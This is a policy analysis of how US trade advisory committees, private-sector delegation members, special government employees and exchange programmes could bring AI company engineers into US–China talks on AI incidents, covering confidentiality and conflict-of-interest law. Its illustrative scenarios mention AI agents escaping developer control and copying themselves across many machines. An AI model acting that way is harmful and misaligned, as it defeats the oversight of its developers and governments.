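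Trade-sensitive papers are easier to handle. Officials can distribute them to members, and USTR posts negotiating documents on a password-protected website where members can read and comment on them from anywhere. Members may not download, print or share the documents, and USTR monitors who logs in and what they open. This system would suit an engineer in San Francisco who could not fly to Washington each time a draft changed. Someone could still photograph the screen, but the record of who had opened the document would help investigators narrow down the source of a leak.

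In Section 135, Congress said that the confidentiality rules should allow members, as far as feasible, to consult the people a negotiation affects. The manual therefore lets members discuss with colleagues subjects that involve trade-sensitive information, provided they do not reveal the information itself. They should avoid specifics, broaden the discussion beyond the point at issue, and ask hypothetical questions that cover all sides of it.

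Suppose US negotiators plan to propose that each government alert the other once an AI agent has been out of its developer's control for six hours. Officials mark the draft as trade-sensitive and show it to an Anthropic engineer on one of the committees. The engineer doubts that six hours is a sensible threshold and wants to consult a colleague who monitors Anthropic's agents.

The engineer may not ask a colleague, "Is six hours out of control the right point at which to alert Beijing?" That would reveal the proposal, the number and the country. Leaving out Beijing would not help much. If the engineer asked whether six hours was long enough to make an incident serious, the colleague would still learn the number and could guess the rest from news reports about the talks.

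An acceptable question would be, "How would you rank incidents in which an agent escapes control for a minute, an hour, a day or a week, and what else would you measure?" The colleague might answer that duration is a poor guide, because an agent could copy itself to a thousand machines in ten minutes. The engineer could then advise the US negotiators to count affected machines as well as hours, without having told the colleague that the proposal existed.

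By asking only general questions, the engineer cannot get a colleague's opinion on the exact wording of a clause, which is often the problem. The government also publishes the membership lists, so the colleague may know that the engineer is an adviser, and a series of questions about runaway agents would then be a clue. A member who is unsure about a question is supposed to check with an official before asking it.

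If officials had classified the draft, the engineer would need to be more careful, because the manual's advice on hypothetical questions applies only to trade-sensitive information. The manual forbids disclosing classified information. A colleague's clearance from another programme would not help in either case. For example, an engineer at OpenAI could not show a trade-sensitive draft to a colleague with a Pentagon clearance, even if that colleague handled far more dangerous secrets.

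### What happens to a company's own secrets

Companies also give information to the government. Suppose Anthropic tells US negotiators in confidence how long it usually takes to notice that an agent has escaped control. The figure would help them choose a realistic threshold, but it would also interest OpenAI and Google, which might have members on the same committee.

Under section 135, officials may show trade secrets and confidential commercial information only to US officials whom USTR has designated and to certain members of Congress and their staff, not to members of the advisory committees. Officials may, on request, show the committees other information that companies submit in confidence. Anyone who receives either kind of information may use it only for trade negotiations and related policy.

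Anthropic should mark its figure as confidential, but the government decides which rule applies. The manual uses the test agencies apply to Freedom of Information Act requests, which it describes as whether disclosure would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The Supreme Court made that test easier for companies to meet in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a year after the manual came out. The Court held that a company need not prove substantial competitive harm if it normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Anthropic's figure would probably qualify.

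Officials may still give a committee combined figures if nobody could trace them to a particular company. This works well in an industry with dozens of firms, but few companies build the most advanced AI models. If three companies reported 15 serious incidents in total and one had reported 9, that company would know the other two had reported 6 between them. If only two companies had reported, each could work out the other's figure. Officials who followed the manual might therefore have to withhold even the totals from a committee on advanced AI.

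### The 2002 audit and what changed afterwards

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, carried out its audit at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. It surveyed 720 of the system's roughly 735 members, 515 of whom replied, and conducted 168 interviews. Members were mostly satisfied with their meetings. For example, 84 percent were satisfied with their opportunities to question officials. But only 39 percent were satisfied with how the government responded to their advice, and 16 percent with how long it took to appoint new members.

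Appointing a member regularly took six months or more, including the paperwork. At the Commerce Department, the security clearance took about 105 days on average. At USTR, it averaged 227 days in fiscal years 1999 to 2001, but fell to 84 days once USTR had the Office of Personnel Management do the work.

Whole committees also stopped working when officials let their charters expire. None of the agriculture committees met between April and October 2001, and a lead negotiator could not consult them on a US offer to Chile.

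Even when a committee was working, officials often consulted it too late. Only 25 percent of members thought the government timed its requests well to a great or very great extent, while 30 percent thought it did so to little or no extent. Several said negotiators tended to bring them a finished agreement and ask what they thought. The top committee went more than 16 months without meeting in 2000 and 2001, and during that time the government completed a free trade agreement with Jordan without formally consulting it.

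These delays weaken the case for the committees, which depends on advisers seeing a position in time to correct it. The delays came from thin staffing and poor planning rather than from the idea of using cleared advisers. The agencies gave each committee about half of one full-time employee's time, not counting the negotiators' own time. But a new committee on AI could easily run into the same problems. The Commerce Department took more than a year to set up its committee on electronic commerce.

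Some companies had less reason to put up with the delays. A USTR negotiator told GAO that a major telecommunications company had stayed out of the system because it could already reach USTR in other ways. The heads of the leading AI companies can also get meetings with senior officials, and they might prefer to talk privately rather than join a committee full of competitors. The committee would then lack the people whose knowledge it most needed.

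The agencies acted on much of the audit. According to GAO's record of the follow-up, USTR and Commerce issued a new manual in March 2004, and the agencies built the secure website so that advisers outside Washington could read draft texts. USTR also began a monthly call with the heads of all the committees, and later surveyed them informally. Of the ten who replied, five said the government now considered their advice more promptly, and seven said they had better opportunities to give it.

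A later review, *International Trade* (Yager 2009), was more mixed. In this testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, Yager reported that agencies had begun to give new advisers interim clearances. Committee heads interviewed in 2007 found the website very useful, but some still felt that officials came to announce decisions rather than to ask for advice. The Labor Advisory Committee did not meet between September 2003 and November 2005, partly because of delays in appointing members. The technical committees on agriculture had not met since the 2006 fiscal year, although a major round of world trade talks was under way.

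### Whether advisers have leaked

It is hard to say how well the advisers have kept secrets. There is no well-known case of investigators publicly tracing a leak to a committee member, but that is weak evidence that none leaked. GAO's audit covered the system's value, membership and management, and did not try to count leaks. An adviser who hinted at a US position over lunch with a manager would leave no trace on the secure website, and neither person would have a reason to report it.

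In one of the best-known leaks of the period, WikiLeaks published a draft chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries were negotiating, in November 2013. The source has never been publicly identified. The draft set out the positions of several governments. Under USTR's 2015 guidelines, advisers get early access to US proposals but see the combined text only "at an appropriate time". If USTR followed a similar practice in 2013, officials from the twelve governments were more likely sources than American advisers.

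Advisers have worried about leaks, mainly by other advisers. After a court ordered the government to add environmental representatives to two industry committees, the head of one committee told GAO that business members would speak less freely because the new members might release sensitive information. AI companies might similarly worry about serving alongside a rival, although a rival would be more likely to use what it heard than to publish it.

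### The committees in 2026

The system is still in place, with 26 committees and about 700 advisers by USTR's count. The industry committees were near the end of a four-year term in 2025, and in March 2026 the government invited applications for the next term, which runs to 2030. USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026) lists 15 industry committees, including one on the digital economy, plus a committee of their chairs. Each can have up to 50 members and meets about six times a year. It is unclear how many of the new members have taken their seats.

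USTR is also renewing the top committee. According to USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Nominations* (2026), almost all of the committee's members will represent outside organisations, and a very few will serve as special government employees under conflict-of-interest rules. The industry committees have no special government employees, so federal conflict-of-interest law does not generally apply to their members.

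The rule on clearances appears to have changed. The 2026 notice for the industry committees requires applicants to be suitable for "moderate risk public trust" and does not mention a Secret clearance. The Industry Trade Advisory Center's *Become an ITAC Advisor*, the Commerce Department's page for applicants, sets the same condition. A public trust finding means officials consider a person reliable enough for sensitive work. The background check can resemble the one for a Secret clearance, but the finding gives no access to classified information. Neither document gives a date or reason for the change, and USTR's guidelines, last amended in 2020, still call for a clearance.

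If the notice gives the full requirement, the industry committees can no longer routinely discuss classified positions, though Commerce might still clear some members separately. Applicants must also agree to sign a nondisclosure agreement that protects "non-public information". This agreement would cover an unclassified draft on AI alerts, which Standard Form 312 does not.

An AI company could therefore propose an engineer for the digital economy committee, but the committee might not be able to advise on the US–China dialogue. Section 135 covers trade policy, and a promise to report runaway AI agents does not clearly qualify, even though China's commerce ministry treats the dialogue as part of economic and trade consultations. Under the 2018 manual, the industry committees may not send written advice to any agency except Commerce and USTR. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks, so a committee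 would have to ask Greer or the commerce secretary to forward its advice there.

The committees are also better suited to questions that can wait than to emergencies. Officials normally ask USTR 15 days in advance to close a meeting to the public, and they cannot change the agenda once USTR has agreed. They can consult members sooner by telephone or email, but members then reply as individuals. An engineer on the committee could help decide beforehand what counts as a serious incident, but when one happened, the government might still need to look outside the committee for someone who understood it and could read the logs.

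## Company employees as members of US delegations

A company engineer who can read the logs could go beyond the role of cleared adviser and attend the talks as a member of the delegation. The engineer would stay on the company's payroll but travel with the officials, sit in the closed session and hear the other government directly. The United States has accredited company employees this way for decades, often for technical meetings on subjects such as telephone networks, radio frequencies and ship safety.

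### The 1979 guidelines

The State Department decides who belongs to a US delegation at a multilateral meeting, and in the 1970s it wanted smaller delegations. The Department of Commerce's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976) reproduces the rules that the State Department sent to other agencies in November 1975. Every delegate had to be indispensable to the work of the meeting. Neither a company's interest in the subject nor its staff's help with the delegation's instructions justified including them. The State Department expected companies to do nearly all their advising before the delegation left. Anyone included in the delegation represented the United States rather than an employer.

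GAO's *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978) found that private advisers had performed an important service in commodity talks but came almost exclusively from industry. According to Rutkowski's *International Forums of Communication* (1980), concern about delegates with business interests at stake led the Justice and State departments to study the problem and hold a public proceeding. In March 1979 the State Department issued final guidelines that limited private participation.

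The guidelines also required the department to publish lists of the delegations that included private individuals. These lists give a good idea of how it applied the limits. An official normally led the delegation, other officials served as alternates and advisers, and company employees were listed last, under the heading "Private Sector Advisers".

What company employees could learn depended on when they joined the delegation. Rutkowski reports that the first planning meetings for a communications conference usually included only government employees, because bringing in company staff raised antitrust, conflict-of-interest and security problems. Officials then drafted position papers setting out the public US position, several fallback positions and a "bottom line". Some of these papers were marked "Delegation Use Only", so a company employee on the delegation could probably read what the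 United States would settle for, if they had any clearance the papers required.

### Which companies sat together

The State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1996) covers meetings held in 1995. That January, the US delegation to a telephone standards meeting in Geneva included employees of AT&T, MCI, Bell Atlantic, NYNEX, IBM and the satellite company COMSAT. AT&T and MCI were competing for long-distance customers in the United States at the time. The same month, advisers from Caterpillar and from the trade associations of car and engine makers accompanied an Environmental Protection Agency official to talks on pollution and energy.

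The State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1994), an earlier list, shows representatives of rival metals companies, some of whom worked in sales, advising together on lead and zinc. It also shows how much the mix of officials and private advisers varied by subject.

| Meeting | Officials | Private advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone standards, Geneva, January 1995 | 4 | 11 |
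| Telephone tariffs, Atlanta, March 1995 | 1 | 4 |
| Lead and zinc, Vienna, October 1992 | 3 | 8 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, Vienna, September 1992 | 26 | 1 |

The government employed many nuclear specialists, and its delegation to the atomic energy agency had only one private adviser, who came from a law firm. The government had far fewer people who knew how telephone companies connected their networks.

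The Atlanta meeting, on how telephone companies charge each other for international calls, shows how hard it can be to tell whose interests an adviser serves. The one US official had two advisers from AT&T, one from MCI and one from Cable & Wireless. The American carriers paid more to foreign telephone companies than they received, so they generally wanted lower charges. But the British parent of Cable & Wireless owned telephone companies in Hong Kong and the Caribbean that collected such payments. Its employee may have given the official excellent advice, but the parent company stood to lose money if the United States secured lower charges.

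Publishing the names lets outsiders notice such conflicts, but too late to do anything about them. The list for 1995 came out in December 1996. A similar delay might suit AI talks well, because it would protect engineers from unwanted attention during the talks, and the public would still eventually learn which companies had taken part.

### Advisers who may not speak

Members of the trade committees who travel with a delegation may not speak or negotiate for the United States. The section of the U.S. Code that sets this limit also requires officials to consult them during the negotiation as far as practicable, so advisers influence the negotiation through the officials.

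Suppose a Chinese delegate proposes that both governments require AI developers to detect any escaped agent within ten minutes. An Anthropic engineer sitting behind the US negotiator could pass a note forward warning that no developer can reliably do this. The negotiator could then ask for a break, hear the reasons and decide how much to admit. If the engineer said it aloud instead, China would learn about a weakness in American monitoring before any official had decided to reveal it.

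The rule against company staff speaking for the United States is less clear when Chinese delegates ask a company engineer a factual question. Explaining how a monitoring system works is not obviously speaking for the United States, and the law gives the head of the delegation some discretion over how advisers take part. However, the Chinese delegates might take the answer as the American view, so a careful head of delegation would either answer personally or say beforehand that the engineer is speaking only about the facts.

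The rule binds trade advisers and might not apply to an AI delegation led by the Treasury. It would still be a sensible default, because it lets the government use the engineer's knowledge without letting the engineer decide what to disclose.

### The exception for telecommunications

Congress allowed company employees to represent the United States in telecommunications. Section 120 of Public Law 97-241, passed in August 1982 and included as a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2012), exempts certain private delegates from four criminal conflict-of-interest provisions of that title. Sections 203 and 205 restrict officials from representing others before the government, section 207 limits what they may do after leaving government, and section 208 bars them from matters in which they or their employers have a financial interest.

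The exemption has several conditions:

- The person must belong to the US delegation to an international telecommunications meeting.
- The government must have specifically designated the person to speak for the United States, or otherwise represent its interests, on a particular matter.
- The secretary of state, or someone the secretary chooses, must certify that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified on that matter.
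- The same official must certify that the designation serves the national interest.
- The person must file the financial disclosure report that special government employees file.

An AT&T engineer could speak for the United States on satellite frequencies, then go back to being an ordinary adviser when the meeting turned to broadcasting. AT&T could keep paying the engineer's salary because the ban on outside pay does not cover people who serve the government without compensation.

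The certificate is a weaker safeguard than it appears because it compares the company's employee only with the officials on the delegation. The State Department could satisfy it by leaving a better-qualified official off the delegation. The department can see what the employee owns from the disclosure report, but section 120 does not require the employee to sell anything or stay out of any discussion.

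Congress gave no reasons in the section itself, but judging from earlier events, it most likely thought the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would keep the Americans who knew most from speaking. In 1979 the United States was preparing for a ten-week world conference on radio frequencies with nearly 2,000 delegates. Rutkowski notes that the State Department had a very small staff for communications, and the other two agencies involved had a few dozen people between them. In many countries the government ran the telephone service, so the engineers who understood it were officials and could speak freely. Their American counterparts worked for private companies. A few months after the State Department issued its guidelines, Congress let the secretary of state waive the conflict-of-interest laws for private delegates to the 1979 conference. Bills to make the waiver permanent were pending in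 1980.

The department sometimes let people from the private sector lead delegations as well as speak. In September 1992 the head of a trade association for telephone companies led the US delegation to a two-week technical meeting in Geneva, with a State Department engineer as the alternate. The 1994 list does not give the legal basis, but section 120 covers meetings of that kind.

### The 1998 comparison with the postal service

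GAO's *Postal and Telecommunications Sector Representation in International Organizations* (1998) compared two delegations from 1994, one to the main conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and one to the congress of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail.

Twenty-six of the 40 people on the telecommunications delegation came from the private sector, including its head and two of the five deputies. The State Department made the head a special government employee with the rank of ambassador. The postal delegation had 32 members, 27 from the US Postal Service and five from the State Department. A trade association whose members included FedEx and United Parcel Service had asked for a place on it, but the Postal Service had refused.

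The private delivery companies argued that the Postal Service had an unfair advantage because it negotiated rules that affected a market where they competed. The Postal Service replied that the rules bound only national postal services, and that companies with no duties under them should not take part in the negotiation. GAO did not say which delegation served the country better. But the complaint shows that a delegation of officials can also have commercial interests if their agency sells the service under discussion.

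GAO also recorded a worry that, in telecommunications, a multinational company could place employees on several countries' delegations. State Department meetings had discussed the conflicts this might create. An American adviser might then negotiate opposite a colleague. This is unlikely in talks with China, but it could happen if the United States held similar talks with Britain, where several American AI companies have large offices.

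### Radio conferences since 2003

The ITU holds a World Radiocommunication Conference every three or four years to revise the treaty on who may use which radio frequencies. *World Radiocommunication Conferences* (Drazenovich, 2005) reviews how the United States prepares for them. The review was for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that manages the federal government's own use of radio. Federal agencies develop their proposals through NTIA, while companies work through an advisory committee of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). NTIA and the FCC then negotiate a common position.

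For the 2003 conference, the State Department added a "core delegation group" made up entirely of government employees. It set goals, settled disputes over US proposals and listed the people who would speak on each subject. Companies wanted to join the group, or at least have a liaison to it, but NTIA replied that this would raise legal problems. Company employees could still join the full delegation, which the State Department usually formed less than six months before the conference.

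Forming the delegation late limits how long company employees hold the government's secrets, but it leaves them little time to correct mistakes. Winstar, a communications company, complained that the United States settled its strategy in a last-minute rush. An industry association asked the government to accredit the delegation about four months ahead, partly to leave time to deal with confidentiality.

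Besides advising, company delegates helped win support from other countries during a conference. The United States assigned delegates to particular countries for this purpose, and Drazenovich writes that the programme relied heavily on people from the private sector. Once the conference ended, company delegates could no longer officially represent the United States.

NTIA judged that the United States had been very successful at these conferences. This gives some support to including companies on delegations, but NTIA was assessing a process it helped to run. Only four outside respondents commented, and three of them were companies or groups with a stake in the results. The review did not compare the outcomes with those of delegations made up only of officials.

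### The dispute over political donations

The government can also choose company delegates for partisan reasons. In April 2005 the United States sent a delegation to a meeting of the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission in Guatemala City. *Bush telecom delegation tack may hurt U.S* (RCR Wireless News, 2005) reported that the George W. Bush administration had removed four industry members because they had donated to Democrats. The four were a telecommunications consultant and employees of Nokia, Qualcomm and iBiquity Digital. Records showed that the consultant had given the Democratic National Committee $500 in 1998.

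The White House defended the policy, but the agencies in charge of telecommunications did not publicly support it. Gregory Rohde, who had led NTIA under Bill Clinton, called it "an unprecedented politicization of the delegation process". Industry lawyers and lobbyists warned that if the government excluded company staff, companies could attend such meetings on their own and might then argue against US positions.

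An AI company would have that option at a large conference but not in a closed session between two governments. If the White House were angry with Anthropic, it could leave Anthropic's engineers off the delegation, even when the talks concerned an Anthropic model. Engineers who wanted to be invited again might also hesitate to tell officials that the government's proposal would not work. A written rule requiring the head of the delegation to choose advisers for their expertise would help a little, but a White House determined to exclude someone could probably find another reason.

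### The 2027 conference and air-service talks

The ITU plans to hold the next World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai in autumn 2027. The FCC again has an advisory committee to develop proposals. If the State Department keeps to its past timetable, it will not form the full delegation until spring or summer 2027. Any company employees on the delegation may have to keep US fallback positions confidential during several weeks in China. Their experience could help whoever plans security for later AI talks.

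Air-service talks are closer in form to the US–China AI dialogue, because they usually involve two governments. Airlines, airports and pilots' unions have often sent advisers or observers with US delegations. Where an agreement limits the number of flights, airlines want their government to win as many as possible, but then compete to operate them. In 2007, for example, United won a new route between Washington and Beijing over bids from American, Continental and Northwest. Rivals can therefore advise the same delegation in bilateral talks. But there is little public evidence on how often airline advisers have passed what they heard to their companies' route planners, so aviation is a weak basis for predicting leaks.

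### What carries over to AI

The telecommunications model fits talks about testing methods or common definitions fairly well. Such talks would set rules for a whole industry, as radio conferences do, and engineers from several companies could check each other's claims. If an OpenAI engineer told the US delegation that a proposed test was impractical, a Google engineer could say whether it was impractical for everyone or only for OpenAI.

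That check would be weaker in a small delegation. The 1994 telecommunications delegation had room for many companies, but a closed session with China might have room for only one or two engineers. The engineer's company could also benefit for longer from what it learned. Radio conferences produce a published treaty, so rivals soon learn the result, whereas the US and China might keep an understanding about AI incidents secret for years.

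Including company employees in a delegation works poorly when the talks concern their own company's conduct. Suppose a Google model damages a Chinese hospital network, and the two governments meet to discuss it. Under a test like the one in section 120, a Google engineer would almost certainly be the best-qualified person to speak for the United States. But the engineer would have a strong reason to play down what Google did wrong, and might fear that an honest answer would be used against Google in court. The engineer would be more useful as a witness than as a delegate, and could leave before the governments discussed blame or remedies.

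Section 120 could authorise an AI engineer to speak for the country only at a telecommunications meeting. The secretary of state may add other telecommunications meetings to those the section names, but a dialogue on AI safety would stretch the term a long way, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. That law could improve on Section 120 by requiring officials to compare engineers with experts across the government, including the testers at CAISI, and by barring engineers from speaking for the country about incidents at their own companies.

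## The case for making engineers temporary government staff

If a company engineer joined the government before the talks, federal conflict-of-interest law would apply without a new act of Congress. Supporters of this approach argue that anyone on a government's side in a closed session should owe duties to that government alone, and that breaking those duties should be a crime. An industry adviser who tilts advice towards an employer has probably broken no law, but an official who advises on a matter that affects their own employer may have committed a crime even if the advice was honest. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the official was biased, which would be very hard if no one else present understood the subject.

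An agency could hire the engineer as an ordinary employee for a year or two. For a shorter job, it could appoint a special government employee, with or without pay. The agency estimates beforehand whether the work will fit within the 130-day limit, and part of a day normally counts as a full day. That is enough time for several rounds of talks, but perhaps not enough to also help run the incident channel all year.

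Congress created this status in 1962 to make it easier for outside experts to work part-time for the government, so it relaxed several of the main federal criminal conflict-of-interest statutes for them.

| Section | Ordinary employee | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | May not take pay for representing others before the government | The ban covers only cases with named parties that the person worked on, plus others in the same agency after more than 60 days' service in a year |
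| 205 | May not represent others before the government, even unpaid | Narrower in the same way as section 203 |
| 207 | After leaving, may never try to influence officials on someone else's behalf in a case with named parties that they worked on | The same, but an extra one-year ban for senior staff applies only after 60 days' service in the final year |
| 208 | May not take part in matters that affect their own finances or their employer's | The same |
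| 209 | May not take outside pay for government work | Does not apply |

Because section 209 does not apply, OpenAI could keep paying an engineer's full salary while the engineer advised the Treasury. The engineer would then owe duties to OpenAI as well as to the state. The law would mainly require the engineer, under section 208, to stay out of government business that affected OpenAI. A violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful.

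### How section 208 works

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 208) forbids officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest, and giving advice counts as taking part. An engineer who passed notes to Bessent but never spoke to the Chinese delegation could therefore break the law.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640*, which interprets the statute, defines a particular matter as one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a distinct and identifiable class of them. Broad policy for a large and varied group does not count. In one example, deciding how the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, because the response affects every part of society, but deciding whether to close a particular oil pipeline in the war zone is.

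Talks on AI could cross that line within an hour. If Bessent and He discussed what AI might do to employment, an engineer from Google could probably take part freely. If they moved on to which models should trigger an alert, and only half a dozen American companies built such models, the discussion would probably become a particular matter. It would certainly become one if they discussed an incident involving a Google AI agent.

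The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics summary *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). The effect can be small. A duty to report incidents every week would probably meet the test because Google would have to pay people to write the reports, but a vague promise to keep talking would not.

Under Section 208, an official's interests also include those of a spouse, a minor child, any organisation where the official is a director or employee, and any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement about a future one. An engineer on leave with a right to return would almost certainly fall under these rules, and so would still have a conflict after selling every share in the company.

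Section 208 does not list former employers, so an engineer who had resigned, sold their company shares and had no promise of a job back would have no conflict under it. Separate ethics rules would usually keep that engineer out of cases involving the old employer for a year, unless the agency gave permission.

### An engineer with $4 million in shares

Suppose an engineer takes leave from a privately held AI company. The engineer owns $4 million of the company's shares and $1 million of diversified index funds. The company has also promised the engineer stock units worth $2 million over the next two years, unless they resign. The Treasury wants the engineer for 40 days, mainly to help negotiate an agreement with China on which incidents each government must report. If the agreement cut the company's value by half a percent, the engineer would lose $20,000 on the shares and $10,000 on the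 units.

The index funds are no problem, because the ethics office exempts diversified funds and small holdings of individual shares. Under the limits it set in 2002, an official could work on a case while owning up to $15,000 of shares in a company that was a party to it. For work on a general rule, the limits were $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. The engineer's shares are worth 160 times the $25,000 limit. Even a much higher limit would not help, because the exemption covers only publicly traded shares and the engineer's are not publicly traded.

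The engineer could sell the shares, if the company allowed it and there was a buyer. If the shares had cost almost nothing, the federal tax could come to about $950,000. Ordinary government employees who must sell to avoid a conflict can often postpone this tax, but Congress excluded special government employees from this relief. The engineer would also have to resign to remove the conflict created by the employer's financial interest, and would normally forfeit the $2 million in stock units. Few people would sell their shares and resign for 40 days' work.

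Recusal means staying out of the matters that cause the conflict. The engineer would lose nothing personally, but would miss the discussion of reportable incidents, which is why the Treasury wanted them. They could still attend a general conversation about AI and employment, but an economist would be more useful there.

The remaining option is a waiver. The official who appoints the engineer can grant one in advance, after full disclosure, by finding in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the engineer's service. The factors to consider under the rules include how large the interest is compared with the person's total wealth and how much the government needs the person. Company stock makes up six-sevenths of this engineer's wealth, so the finding would be hard to defend.

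A narrower waiver might be easier to justify. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an archived guide to the statute, explains that ethics officials often waive a conflict for general policy but require recusal from matters that involve specific parties. Under such a waiver, the engineer could help define a reportable incident but would leave when the talks turned to their own company's model. The public could learn that the engineer was involved, because anyone can ask for a copy of the waiver, although the agency may withhold parts of it.

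Congress set an easier waiver test for special government employees on federal advisory committees. The official only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A delegation is not an advisory committee, so the Treasury could use this waiver to consult the engineer in Washington but probably not to bring them into the closed session.

### The Pentagon's exchange programme

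The Defense Department can also borrow an engineer without hiring one. Section 1599g of Title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1599g Public-private Talent Exchange*, allows the department to host a company's employee for between three months and two years, and for up to four years in some cases. The company keeps paying the person and may not charge the cost to a federal contract. The borrowed employee, or detailee, counts as a Defense Department employee under section 208 and most of the other conflict-of-interest statutes.

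The programme has a stricter safeguard against leaks than any of the arrangements for advisers or delegates. The exchange law is meant to keep detailees from seeing trade secrets or other unpublished information their home company could profit from. Standard Form 312 depends on people keeping quiet about what they have already learned, and officials may never find out if someone discloses it.

This rule would make an Anthropic engineer nearly useless in a closed session on AI incidents. If the engineer learned that the US delegation would accept a three-day reporting deadline, Anthropic could use that to plan its staffing. If a Chinese official admitted that a laboratory's agents kept escaping, Anthropic could use the admission to win customers. Officials who applied the law strictly would have to send the engineer out before either subject came up.

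The law also bars detailees from work that is "inherently governmental in nature". The secretary of defense could make exceptions in writing until Congress removed that power in 2021. Federal contracting rules list the conduct of foreign relations as an inherently governmental function, so a detailee could not negotiate with China. They could still help officials prepare, for example by using published research to design a test for dangerous behaviour.

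### The intelligence agencies' version

The intelligence agencies have a similar programme, and its rules would suit AI talks better. The U.S. Code's *Title 50 § 3334* lists artificial intelligence among the fields exchanges should focus on. According to the fuller text in PolicyRisk's *§3334 Intelligence Community Public-private Talent Exchange*, a company employee can stay for up to five years in total and can do inherently governmental work if the agency head requests it in writing.

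The bar on information is also narrower. Since 2024 the law has denied detailees access to trade secrets and "proprietary information" that would help their home company. That would cover a rival's account of how its safeguard failed, but probably not the US government's fallback position, because "proprietary" normally describes information that belongs to a business. An engineer on this programme could therefore learn what the United States planned to offer China, and the government would have to rely on the engineer's promise not to repeat it.

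The Treasury and the State Department each have an intelligence office. In principle, either could borrow an engineer under this law and lend the engineer's expertise to the delegation. It is unclear how often the agencies have borrowed anyone from an AI company. *Intelligence Community Public-Private Talent Exchange Pilot* (2022), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), described tours of 6 to 12 months for AI experts from industry, but at that stage ODNI was only sending out its own officers and was still working on the procedures for hosting company staff.

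Most other agencies have no such option. The general law on staff exchanges covers universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations, but not ordinary companies. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* found that Congress had authorised only a few exchanges with the private sector. CAISI would therefore normally have to appoint a company's engineer rather than borrow one.

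### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their civilian jobs and joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year.

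Military officers have stronger duties than civilian appointees, since officers on duty must obey lawful orders and can face a court martial. But 120 hours is only about 6 percent of a normal working year, and the executives spent the rest of the year on their companies' business or their own.

Critics objected that these companies sold or hoped to sell technology to the armed forces. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. No evidence links Weil's commission to the contract, and the Army said it would keep the four away from projects that could benefit their companies. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the Army does not publish what the four work on. A closed session with China would be even harder to check.

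### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration's Tech Force applies the idea of temporary service on a larger scale. The government planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year jobs (Defense One, *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force' aims to*, 2025). It had about 500 by November 2026, according to Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the programme (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes a Pentagon branch of the programme.

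Tech Force had about 30 partner companies by January, including Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). These companies supply some of the managers, who can take leave from their jobs rather than resign. OPM later added partners such as Scale AI and Cognition AI, which can also nominate employees for temporary service.

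These managers serve too long to be special government employees, so section 209 applies to them. OPM worried that stock units a manager received from an employer while in government might count as illegal outside pay. It called this "an existential challenge" because nearly everyone it hoped to recruit from the private sector had some form of deferred stock. According to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), the Justice Department has now agreed that people on leave can keep unvested stock units.

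That opinion settled the pay issue but not the conflict of interest. A Microsoft manager who keeps the units still has a stake in Microsoft, so section 208 still keeps the manager out of matters that affect the company. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that OPM would add safeguards, such as barring former private-sector employees from procurement decisions. That restriction would not help much in diplomacy, where an engineer could benefit a company without buying anything from it.

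Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, told Nextgov that the new recruits "may still be beholden to an outside employer". CREW later asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner (*IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, August 2026). Kupor's agency sets the programme's safeguards, so the complaint matters even if the investigation clears him.

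### David Sacks and his waivers

Sacks served as a special government employee while remaining a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures. The White House granted him one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. The cryptocurrency waiver, from March 2025, stated that Sacks and the firm had sold more than $200 million of related holdings, at least $85 million of which was his. It concluded that his remaining interests were too small to affect his work.

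Critics thought Sacks had kept too many of his investments. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among them. Sacks denied having a conflict and said government service had cost him money. Democratic members of Congress had also asked whether he was staying within the limit of 130 days a year. Outsiders could not easily tell because the White House did not publish a count.

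Sacks's case shows how much depends on the official who grants the waiver. The White House counsel who approved his waivers worked for the president who had chosen Sacks. If Trump wanted a particular AI executive at the talks with China, an official in the same position would decide whether the executive's millions of dollars in shares were "substantial".

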